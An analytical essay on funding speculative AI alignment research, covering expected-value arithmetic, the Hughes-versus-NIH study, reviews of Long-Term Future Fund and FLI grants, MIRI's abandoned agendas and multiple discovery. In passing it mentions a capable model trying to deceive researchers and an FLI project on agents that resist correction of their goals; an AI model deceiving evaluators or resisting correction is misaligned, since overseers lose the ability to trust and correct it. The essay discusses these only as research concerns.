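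The condition so far applies only if the worst a grant can do is waste its cost. If the grant can also do harm, the funder has to subtract the expected harm, which is the chance of harm times its size times the share that would not have happened without the grant. A $100,000 grant with a 2% chance of doing $10 million of good brings an expected $200,000, twice its cost. If it also has a 1% chance of doing $10 million of harm, the expected net benefit falls to $100,000 and the grant only breaks even.

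The analogy with venture capital fails here because an ordinary start-up investor can lose no more than the money invested, whereas a philanthropist can lose the whole grant and also leave other people worse off. Large harms are as hard to estimate as large benefits because both are rare. If one grant in a thousand does serious damage, most funders will never have seen it happen.

Karnofsky said he chose his historical examples for the size of their impact, whether or not it was good. One was the funding of the American conservative legal movement, which readers will consider a benefit or a harm depending on their politics. The examples are therefore evidence that philanthropy can change a great deal, but a donor needs a separate argument that the change will be for the better. Karnofsky suggested considering the best and worst plausible cases, and looking harder for counterarguments when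 the worst case is bad. Coefficient Giving now says it aims for projects whose worst case is acceptable. This is sensible, but it excludes few projects unless someone can say in advance what the worst case is. Critics of RLHF now complain that it made language models useful enough to sell. A funder looking for ways the research might go wrong could easily have missed this effect, because it resulted from the research going well.

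### Scientists with room to fail

Biomedical research offers some evidence on whether tolerating failure produces more hits. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation, with similar scientists who depended on standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder in the field.

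Azoulay and colleagues begin with a success story. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three projects, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. They note that his story might be atypical, and then follow whole groups of scientists.

A standard NIH grant paid for a particular project, usually for three to five years, and was hard to renew if the project had failed. Hughes typically appointed a person for five years and let them change direction. The first review was lenient, and anyone who lost the appointment got two more years of funding. Still, about 15% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost it at the second.

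The study started with 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed from 1993 to 1995 and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. A simple comparison would have favored Hughes, because its investigators already had more highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from their earlier papers, NIH funding and traits such as career age and type of laboratory. They dropped four Hughes investigators whose records were too strong for any prize winner to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Hughes investigators, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

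By this method, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. The groups began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments. Hughes investigators also had about 35% more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower on citations than anything they had published before. The number of papers in the least-cited quarter of the field showed no statistically significant increase, but these scientists wrote so few of them that the estimate is very imprecise.

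The increase in flops is hard to explain if Hughes had simply picked better scientists. It suggests that the scientists took more risks, and the keywords on their papers also point to newer topics and a larger change from their earlier work. But the appointments were not random, and Azoulay and colleagues admit that the judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something important.

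The study does not show that the successes made up for the failures. Hughes investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, and there is no per-dollar figure for the most-cited papers. If a Hughes investigator cost more than about twice as much as a comparable NIH-funded scientist, the programme bought fewer top-1% papers per dollar. It is also unclear which feature of the programme made the difference. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) interprets the result as evidence of a riskier strategy, but notes that Hughes funding was also larger and lasted longer. A funder who copied only the tolerance of failure might not get the same effect.

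Citations are also spread much more evenly than the payoffs Karnofsky had in mind, but one person can still move the average. The 73 Hughes investigators had a mean of 10,550 career citations and a median of 6,672. One of them had 117,401, and without that scientist the mean would be about 9,070.

Much of this may not carry over to alignment. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for less exceptional scientists, and that the detailed feedback Hughes gives would be hard to provide to many more people. Hughes looked for people who already had a major paper of their own, whereas many applicants with an unusual alignment agenda have no such record. The Long-Term Future Fund's small grants to individuals were also very different from a five-year appointment with a soft landing. Hughes investigators could abandon a failing idea without losing their funding, which is close to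 the opposite of paying someone to persist with an agenda that most colleagues reject. The study supports giving good researchers long, flexible funding more than it supports choosing unpopular ideas.

Capecchi also had strong evidence within four years that his method worked. Alignment researchers can test a method on today's models, but a good result may not show whether it would work on a much more capable model that was trying to deceive them. So a funder may be tolerating failures it cannot recognise.

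### Reasons that need no track record

A defender of speculative funding can make the case without citing past successes. AE Studio, a company that works on what it calls neglected approaches to alignment, argues that most possible directions are unexplored while talent and funding concentrate on a few consensus agendas. It accepts that any one of these directions is unlikely to work, but expects that trying many greatly improves the odds of finding one that does. The company invites funders to support its work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company.

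The chance that at least one of many speculative approaches works depends on each one's chance of success and on whether they tend to fail together. If 100 approaches each have an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99.9%. But if each has a 0.01% chance, 100 approaches have only a 1% chance of including a success. Approaches can also fail together, for instance because they all assume that future AI systems will resemble today's. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some shared assumption is wrong and none of the approaches can work, and that otherwise each has an independent 2% chance. Each approach's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 works falls from 63% to 43%, and adding more approaches can never raise it above 50%.

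Diversification justifies funding approaches that would fail for different reasons. It does not favour neglected approaches as such, since ten unpopular agendas may share an assumption that a popular one avoids. Someone also has to be able to recognise the approach that works. AE Studio says it gives researchers engineering teams and computing power to find out quickly which ideas are real. This would help a great deal wherever a quick test is possible.

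AE Studio's programme is based on the view that alignment will survive further training only if it also makes the model more capable. Its success could therefore speed up the development of the systems that the research is meant to make safe. A funder who thinks this dangerous should subtract the harm from *V* itself, because the harm would come with the success.

Diminishing returns are a stronger reason to look at small agendas. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for dividing its money among several causes. Suppose each doubling of an agenda's total funding brings the same amount of progress. The next dollar would then do as much good in an agenda that has received $200 million as in one that has received $1 million only if the larger agenda were 200 times as promising. Real agendas may not follow this rule, because some need expensive computing or a large team before they produce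 anything, so the first million dollars may achieve less than the tenth.

Karnofsky's reading of the casebook offers a little evidence that crowding matters. Of the 100 programmes, 78 began after 1950, but nine of the 14 he found most impressive were older. He suggested there was now less left for philanthropists to do, since American government spending on health had grown from 0.26% of national income in 1902 to about 7% in 2009. But the older programmes had also had more time to show results, and people compiling such a book in 2007 were unlikely to remember a programme from the 1920s unless it was a great success.

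An agenda may also be small because people have looked at it and turned it down. Karnofsky warned that a funder without deep knowledge of a field will tend to pick projects that others rejected for good reasons. Suppose that 10% of ideas are good, and that a typical funder rejects half of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. If five funders have independently rejected an idea, the chance that it is good falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If nobody has looked at it, the chance is still 10%. A large enough difference in existing funding could outweigh even that 17-fold drop, so a rejected idea may still be worth a small grant. But a funder should find out whether an idea was rejected or overlooked, and asking the people who turned it down takes very little effort.

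Failures can also be useful. Write *L* for the value of what others learn from a failed project, and the condition becomes

*p* × *k* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

The earlier $100,000 grant, with a 2% chance of success, *k* = 0.1 and *V* = $20 million, has an expected value of only $40,000 from the hoped-for success. For the grant to break even, the lessons from a failure would have to be worth about $61,000. That is possible if the researcher shows clearly why an idea cannot work and several others were about to spend a year on it. It is much less likely if the money ran out before anything was settled, or if nobody wrote up the result. If an agenda is so obscure that nobody else would have tried it, proving that it fails saves nobody any time, although people may still learn something about the problem.

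Researchers may also learn from their own failures, but this is hard to distinguish from survivorship bias. *Early-career setback and future career impact* describes two ways an early failure could be linked to later success. The failure may teach researchers something or make them work harder, or it may drive out the less determined ones, leaving those who would have done well anyway. A funder who notices that its best grantees had earlier failed projects would have to find the people who failed and left the field before concluding that the grantees learned from failure.

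## Counting the alignment grants that led nowhere

Funders of alignment research have often explained why they made particular grants, but have written much less about how those grants turned out. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants in 2021, was surprised that neither the fund nor any large donor to it had already done so. The only evidence about failures is therefore a few partial counts. They measure different things, so the hit rate can differ several-fold depending on which count is used.

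### One history, several hit rates

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants to 40 people, who work on 10 agendas and produce 25 distinct ideas. Mainstream researchers adopt one of the ideas. Three people worked on the agenda that produced it, using 12 of the grants.

| What the evaluator counts | Successes | Total | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, crediting only the one that paid for the key result | 1 | 100 | 1% |
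| Ideas | 1 | 25 | 4% |
| People | 3 | 40 | 7.5% |
| Agendas | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Grants, crediting all 12 in the successful agenda | 12 | 100 | 12% |

All five rates are correct. A funder deciding on a single application needs the rate for grants, while a donor who might support an agenda for ten years needs the rate for agendas. It is a mistake to use one row's rate for another, for example by giving a single grant a 10% chance of success because one agenda in ten succeeded. This mistake is easy to make in alignment because the success stories are about ideas and most of the records are about grants.

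The rate also depends on how success is defined. A grantee might deliver what they promised, do as well as the funder expected, influence other alignment researchers, or see mainstream machine learning researchers adopt their idea. A workshop delivers what was promised if it takes place and people come. Most projects that deliver what they promised will not produce an idea that mainstream researchers adopt.

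A funder's hit rate also depends on how long the evaluator waits before counting. Suppose that mainstream researchers will eventually adopt 5% of the ideas a funder backs, and that half of the remaining adoptions happen in each eight-year period. The hit rate will be 0.8% after two years and 2.5% after eight. This matters a lot when funding is growing fast. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety work in 2026 as it did in 2024, so most of the money it has ever spent on this work will soon be only a year or two old. Dividing all the successes so far by all the spending so far would make its record look worse each year, even if its grants were as good as ever. An evaluator can avoid this by judging each year's grants after the same number of years.

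### Sempere's review of 28 grants

The best public count of this kind is small. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* covers the grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. The fund had new managers by then, who made more grants and more speculative ones than their predecessors, and published longer explanations. By the time of Sempere's review, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

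Sempere searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged what he found. He worked mostly alone and contacted few people, to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. He left out five grants totaling $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 as follows.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
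| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. What happened to the six unclear ones could change this a good deal. At first Sempere was inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants he found work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. The safest approach is to calculate the rate twice:

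lowest rate = known successes ÷ all grants

highest rate = (known successes + unclear cases) ÷ all grants.

The same can be done with the money instead of the number of grants, and with the five excluded grants treated as unclear.

| | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 23 grants, by number | 48% | 74% |
| 23 grants, by money | 41% | 76% |
| All 28 grants, by number | 39% | 79% |
| All 28 grants, by money | 33% | 81% |

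Adding another thousand grants would reduce sampling error, but if a quarter of those were also unclear, the gap between the lowest and highest possible rates would stay just as wide. The evaluator can narrow it only by finding out what happened to the unclear grants. Those grants averaged about $48,000, against $30,000 for the rest, so they affect the rate more when it is calculated by money than by number of grants. By contrast, the mutual funds with missing records tended to be small.

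Sempere gave the success rate as "30 to 40%", which is lower than his table implies, and he did not show how he got it. Counting all 28 grants and treating every unclear or excluded one as a failure would fit his figure, since that gives 39% by number and 33% by money. But he said that he left the five excluded grants out of his percentages, so the match may be a coincidence, or he may have been speaking loosely.

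It is also hard to say which grants succeeded. When a reader asked whose expectations he had used, Sempere replied that he judged each grant by whether it achieved the fund's stated purpose for it or something similarly valuable. So a very ambitious project could fail despite doing more good than a modest one that passed. The test is particularly awkward for long shots. If a grant with a 2% chance of a breakthrough produces nothing, it has turned out as expected, but few people would call it a success.

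Sempere found his 30–40% success rate intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One reader instead wondered whether so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Another pointed out that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the value. The categories show whether a grant beat expectations but not by how much, so they don't show whether the successes made up for the failures.

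Many of the grants were not for alignment agendas. Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the viewers became researchers or donors. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. He said the grant kept the centre running until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected. Other grants paid for conferences and workshops, which mostly took place as planned, and at least one paid for somebody to learn new skills.

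These may all have been good uses of money, but none tests whether a marginal alignment idea will catch on. Sempere did not publish how many of the 23 grants were for research agendas, nor did he ask whether mainstream researchers had adopted anything. Defenders of heterodox funding who quote his 48% as an unusual agenda's chance of success would be wrong by an unknown and probably very large amount. It would be the same mistake for critics to cite the six disappointing grants as evidence that such agendas fail.

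Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. This is unsurprising, and it is based on very few cases. But if it holds more widely, it is a reason to favour people with some results over people with only an intriguing proposal. Sempere acknowledged the drawback that someone has to do the early work without pay.

### Why the failures stay private

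Sempere published two assessments, both of successful grants. He kept the rest private because a bad review might hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because he could easily be wrong. He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers and asked other people whether he should publish it. His reasons are decent, but as a result the public learned only the names of successes, even though the review was designed to include failures.

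Later records have gaps for similar reasons. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants, worth $12.16 million, between January 2022 and April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Grantees might want privacy for many reasons unrelated to how their projects go, and the fund describes grants when it makes them, before anyone knows the outcome. So these omissions need not bias a hit rate the way the closing of bad mutual funds biases average returns. But nobody outside the fund can check, and about one grant in six is a large share to leave out when calculating a hit rate.

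An evaluator could publish the totals without the names, as Sempere did. Readers could then calculate a rate, but they couldn't check the judgements or apply a stricter test. Grantees could agree at the outset that someone will publish a short account of the result after a few years, so that an unflattering account would be normal and less embarrassing.

### The 37 grants of 2015

The most promising group to follow is an older one, the teams that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015. In January of that year, Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift to the institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Almost 300 teams applied, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), and the institute chose 37. The rejected teams could serve as a comparison group.

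The institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) gives the total as $7.1 million, while its page for the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives it as $6.5 million. The larger figure fits better with the known contributions. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes a plan to spend $6 million of Musk's gift, and Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million.

These grants all came from one competition more than ten years ago, so their ideas have had time to reach the mainstream. Few academics worked on AI safety in 2015, so many of the proposals were probably outside what most machine learning researchers would have considered. An evaluator could follow all 37 grants, as Elton and colleagues followed mutual funds.

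Nobody seems to have published such a study. The closest is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written about a year and a half after the projects began. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought that four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and that nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Together these make up 13 of the 37 projects, or 35%. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because he hadn't evaluated the projects in depth. They were also forecasts of the projects' value, not findings about their results.

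Open Philanthropy looked at progress more directly for about eight projects that had been below the funding cut-off when it decided to contribute. It read their first-year reports and concluded that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That success rate is based on grantees' own accounts of their first year and leaves out 29 other projects. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 16%, if all 29 disappointed, to 95%, if they all went well.

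The institute also counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, slightly more than one per project, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The papers show that the researchers were working, but a paper can easily be published without anyone using it. Like Sempere, Open Philanthropy was reluctant to single people out. It mostly avoided naming projects so that it could give its impressions without damaging anyone's reputation.

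The 37 projects on the institute's list differed widely. One proposed a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. The Hastings Center, which studies ethics, proposed three workshops and a special report. IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, proposed a way to keep a self-improving machine benevolent by putting it under pressure as it learned and watching how well it kept to its constraints. Another team wanted to build toy models of an agent with no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. The institute gives the status of the whole programme as "Completed", but that means something quite different for a summit than for research on a self-improving machine. The grants ranged from $20,000 to about $1.5 million, so here too a rate based on the number of grants could be far from one based on the money spent.

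Anyone can trace a few of the grants further. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the research group AI Impacts received $49,310, enough to help keep one part-time researcher until September 2016. The group proposed to compare the computing power of brains and supercomputers and to look for sudden jumps in the history of technology. This work could help people judge how soon AI will become dangerous, but it isn't an alignment method that machine learning researchers could adopt, so an evaluator counting vindicated ideas should leave it out of the total rather than record a failure.

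Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000 for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". He wanted a system to act as its human operator would have chosen if involved in every decision. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, described a plan to have people evaluate only the decisions where their judgement would teach the system most, as one part of the project. She listed three courses at a summer programme under the project, but no papers. An evaluator who relied on that list alone would probably have recorded a small grant with few results.

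In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published one of the papers that established RLHF. How to count his grant depends on the choices described earlier. Christiano became very influential. The idea in his proposal is related to RLHF but not the same, and most of the agenda (using AI systems to help people judge systems more capable than themselves) is still a research problem. Success by any of these measures would not show whether the $50,000 contributed to the 2017 paper. Generous and strict evaluators could both defend their scores, so they should agree on the rule before they reach his grant.

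### What happened to MIRI's research

A grant with no visible result may have failed, meaning that somebody tried the idea properly and it did not work. But the researcher may also have run out of money halfway, or finished the work without publishing it. The idea may be dormant, with nobody working on it although nobody has shown it is wrong. Or other researchers may have taken it up under another name. A search for papers could find nothing in any of these cases, yet they mean different things for a funder. A real failure is a reason to expect less from similar ideas. Unfinished work may only show that the grant was too small, and work that others took up may belong among the successes.

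The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-documented example of how hard these cases are to separate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000. From 2013 its main programme was Agent Foundations, research on the mathematics of idealised agents. Few academics did anything similar, so the programme is as clear an example of a heterodox agenda as any in alignment.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy put unusual effort into judging MIRI's research. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy, chosen with some preference for newer staff. Four technical advisers, including Christiano, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four written papers in pairs, and outside academics reviewed them too. Two people assessed the fifth result, on logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours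 trying to understand the research.

The reviewers found most of the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. One paper was a notable exception, and opinions of another were mixed. According to one summary of the discussion, the five results together amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial, and they agreed that doing so was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

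MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than there was time for, whether or not the work was good. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews are very weak evidence against the agenda, because good research would have received them too. But then a funder has almost no way to tell whether such an agenda is succeeding. Open Philanthropy partly accepted this difficulty, admitting that few people were clearly qualified to judge the work and noting that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

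Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000 instead. Its reasons included the uncertainty of its own assessment, the value of having people in the field who thought differently, and MIRI's early work in explaining why it is hard to give an AI system the right values. It later renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years. To judge whether the 2016 grant succeeded, an evaluator has to ask what it was for. Mainstream adoption of Agent Foundations was only one of several results Open Philanthropy hoped for, and apparently not the one it thought most likely.

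By then MIRI was putting much of its effort into research, begun in 2017 and mostly kept private, on new foundations for AI that would not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) included a statement by its director, Nate Soares, that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

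The difference between those explanations matters a great deal to a funder. A second attempt by other people might be worth funding if the team carried out the work badly, but not if the theory was wrong. Some staff still had hope in the theory and were trying to rescue the research. The work also stopped partly because Soares thought it was going too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. That reason depends on one organisation's forecast and doesn't show that the theory was wrong.

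Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they have not seen the work. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, and these directions had been its largest focus for several years, though it also ran other programmes. It deserves credit for announcing the failure more plainly than most organisations do. But another group with a similar idea would know only that capable people had given up on something like it, not which step had failed. MIRI also warned that its published research was not representative of the whole, so even a careful reader would get the wrong impression of what it had tried.

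Agent Foundations ended differently. MIRI continued that work alongside its private research, and in 2020 it highlighted two new mathematical frameworks from its public output, one for describing agents and one for reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is true. Malo Bourgon later explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would put policy and communications ahead of research, because it had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most dangerous development. Research was to continue as a lower priority, but in August 2024 Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the Agent Foundations team. After just over a month out of work, he had not found new funding but was returning to his research anyway.

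The team closed although nobody had refuted its agenda, and at least one member tried to carry on. MIRI's leaders doubted that any alignment research would succeed in time, a judgement about the whole field as much as about this agenda. Although an evaluator might call the work unfinished, the decision to close the team is still some evidence against the agenda, because MIRI would presumably have kept the team if it had been close to a solution.

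Not everyone at MIRI regards the team as a failure. In a 2025 discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI more broadly. This is an insider's opinion in a conversation about donations. The claim about the team's influence could be true among alignment researchers but false in mainstream machine learning. Someone could test it by checking how often papers by people unconnected to MIRI use the team's concepts, and whether those papers need them.

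Even the number of agendas MIRI has tried is uncertain. MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on making smarter-than-human AI safe. In Bourgon's more detailed history, MIRI began by trying to build such AI as quickly as possible and turned to alignment around 2003. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 mainly building communities, 2013 to 2016 on Agent Foundations, and 2017 to 2020 on new research. An evaluator could reasonably count one agenda or four, and that choice would determine whether the total includes one failure or several.

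### What became of whole directions

In 2026 one writer compiled a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, from 2005 to June 2026, and sorted them into 18 directions such as interpretability, governance and agent foundations. The events include new organisations, papers, grants and changes of strategy. The writer also searched a large archive of preprints for terms associated with each direction, to see whether researchers were still publishing on it.

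The event list and the preprint counts often disagree. Reward modelling, the work that developed into RLHF, looks abandoned in the event list, where its last entry is from 2017, but the number of preprints that matched terms for RLHF and its close relatives rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Reward modelling had stopped producing events in AI safety because it had become ordinary machine learning. The writer treats it as the clearest case of a direction that was absorbed, and also counts value learning, the study of how a machine could learn human values, as absorbed.

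Interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities are all growing. The writer's examples of directions that faded are agent foundations and early macrostrategy, which is broad philosophical reasoning about risks to humanity's future. Each lost an important home in 2024, when MIRI changed its mission and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed. But the writer warns that a direction's absence from the data doesn't mean work on it has stopped. Agent foundations still appears in preprints, and because the name is newer than the work, a search for it will miss much of what people published earlier.

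RLHF also illustrates the waiting time. Someone who reviewed the field in 2021, when Sempere was reviewing the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, would have found 25 matching preprints. Four years later they would have found about 70 times as many, while the number of preprints on AI safety as a whole rose about elevenfold. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the writer kept widening the search terms and some papers match several directions, but the delay is far too large for the search to explain. This doesn't mean agent foundations will grow the same way. Most ideas that had few papers by 2021 probably still have few, and nobody writes about their growth.

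Only three of the 14 closures and changes of focus the writer lists were closures. This is weak evidence that directions in AI safety rarely fail, because the list includes only what someone wrote down. A new organisation has a website and an announcement, while a project that peters out leaves no event that can be dated. The writer also covered recent years in much more detail than early ones, and says that the number of events is a biased measure of activity.

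The funding data also have gaps, and include only about $1 million of grants for interpretability. Yet Open Philanthropy made a single round of grants worth $15.7 million for alignment work with deep learning, and the recipients included interpretability researchers at five universities. Some of this money may be in the $83.6 million of grants that the writer could not assign to a particular safety direction. The data also list the funder and research direction without recording the recipient in a usable form, so nobody can use the list to look up what came of a particular grant.

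The dataset has 79 grants across two decades, while the Long-Term Future Fund alone made 327 in the 16 months that Bergal and colleagues covered. The 18 directions are also the ones that became well enough known to have a name. If somebody spent a year on an idea in 2016 with a grant of $20,000, convinced nobody and took a job elsewhere, the idea would probably never have counted as a direction.

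## Whether an idea would have appeared anyway

Even a complete count of grants would show only how often funded ideas caught on. Other people might have had many of those ideas anyway, perhaps quite soon. To judge what the funded researchers added, an evaluator has to estimate when someone else would have had the same idea and how their version would have differed.

The date determines the acceleration. Roughly,

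value added = years of acceleration × value per year + lasting difference in direction.

Suppose an idea brings 6 units of benefit a year, and others would have reached it two years later. Over ten years the idea yields 60 units, but the first group added only 12, because the world would have had the idea for the other eight years anyway. Then *k* in the break-even condition for grants would be at most 0.2, and lower if another funder would have paid for the work.

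The last term covers cases where the first version shapes what comes later. If the rivals' version would have been worth 7 units a year, but the first version becomes so entrenched that nobody switches, the world loses 1 unit in each of the eight remaining years, and the value added falls from 12 to 4. If the rivals' version would have been worth only 5 units a year and would have become just as entrenched, the value added rises to 20.

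Sometimes both differences are tiny. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, describe two teams that worked out the structure of the same pair of joined proteins. The team in California uploaded its result to a confidential database on 27 March 2013, and the team in Leiden did so a week later. The database released the Californian structure in June and the Dutch one in August. The Leiden team wrote that the two proteins fitted together in essentially the same way in both structures. If the Californians had never started, biologists would have waited about two months longer for nearly the same result.

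### How often two groups find the same thing

Many people have suspected that most discoveries are like this. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of multiple discovery in 1922, though critics harshly criticized the list for being vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The sociologist Robert Merton found about 260 cases in 1961. He also noticed that people had been independently arriving at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early 19th century, as Brian Potter recounts in an essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025).

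Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). If only one person made a discovery, he thought, that was because others heard about it before they got there. A second discoverer supports this hypothesis, but the absence of one doesn't count against it. Merton had better evidence in Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unknown at his death. Other scientists, who could not have read his work, later made the same discoveries. Someone could go through a whole set of unpublished notebooks like his and count how many of the findings others had reached by a given date. That would give a rate of rediscovery, which a list of famous coincidences can't.

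Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. A heterodox agenda lacks that attention almost by definition, so a funder could accept Merton's theory and still think that a neglected idea might take a long time to appear.

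Lists of multiple discoveries, like lists of successful grants, leave out the total number of cases, so Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that included it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance per project was about 2.5%. That is consistent with the 63% figure, since a scientist who runs 40 projects with a 2.5% chance each has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. The rate for patents was much lower. Between 1998 and 2014, American patent officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, which Clancy estimates at 0.02% of successful applications.

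Hill and Stein made the most careful modern count. Journals require structural biologists to upload each new protein structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for separate teams that had each uploaded the same protein, or a closely similar one, before either result was public. From 1999 to 2017 they found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. Their count includes teams that finished the work but never published it, whom a search of journals would miss, but it leaves out teams that were a year behind. It is also fairly easy to tell when two teams have found the same protein structure, because each protein has one right structure. This is harder in alignment, where two researchers can start from the same worry and produce methods too different to count as the same idea.

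A near tie is also much less likely than someone else eventually publishing the same idea. Clancy relates the two probabilities by assuming that the chance of someone else publishing an idea is the same every year. The last column of this table applies his assumption to the idea worth 6 units a year, with any rival version published at the end of a year.

| Yearly chance that others reach the idea | Chance that nobody does in 20 years | Average wait | Value added over ten years, out of 60 |
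|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 50 years | 55 |
| 3% | 54% | 33 years | 53 |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years | 39 |
| 50% | about one in a million | 2 years | 12 |

Clancy estimates that others have a 2–3% chance each year of reaching the idea in an ordinary paper, and he uses 10% to illustrate what an important idea might face. The two-year lead in the first example therefore assumes very strong competition. Even at 10% a year, the first group would deserve credit for about two-thirds of the value over ten years. But a constant yearly chance fits alignment poorly because the field is growing quickly, and others are probably more likely to reach a given idea now than when the early grants were made.

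Clancy has good reason to use a higher rate for important ideas. In structural biology, papers on proteins that several teams had raced to solve received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* explains this with a model in which the most promising projects draw the most competitors. Potter's count fits the pattern. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* he looked for other inventors of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and concluded that multiple invention was extremely common. This can be consistent with Clancy's rates, which mostly describe ordinary papers, because Potter started from inventions that had changed history.

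Wars offer some evidence about how a rival version of an idea might differ. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, their citations of enemy papers fell by 85%, and the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. These cases, which Clancy also reviews, suggest that a second group may spend decades on different questions instead of reaching the same answer slightly later. But when Soviet mathematics became available to Americans, the total number of papers and citations did not change much. Perhaps the most important results had already reached America, or each side had found them separately.

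### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

In 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked readers of the forum LessWrong for examples of discoveries that nobody else was anywhere near making. He reasoned that studying multiple discoveries, which several people make independently, is useful for learning which parts of history were inevitable, but that people who want their own research to make a difference should study the exceptions. He tentatively suggested Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. The closest work to Shannon's that he knew of was 20 years older and had none of the core ideas.

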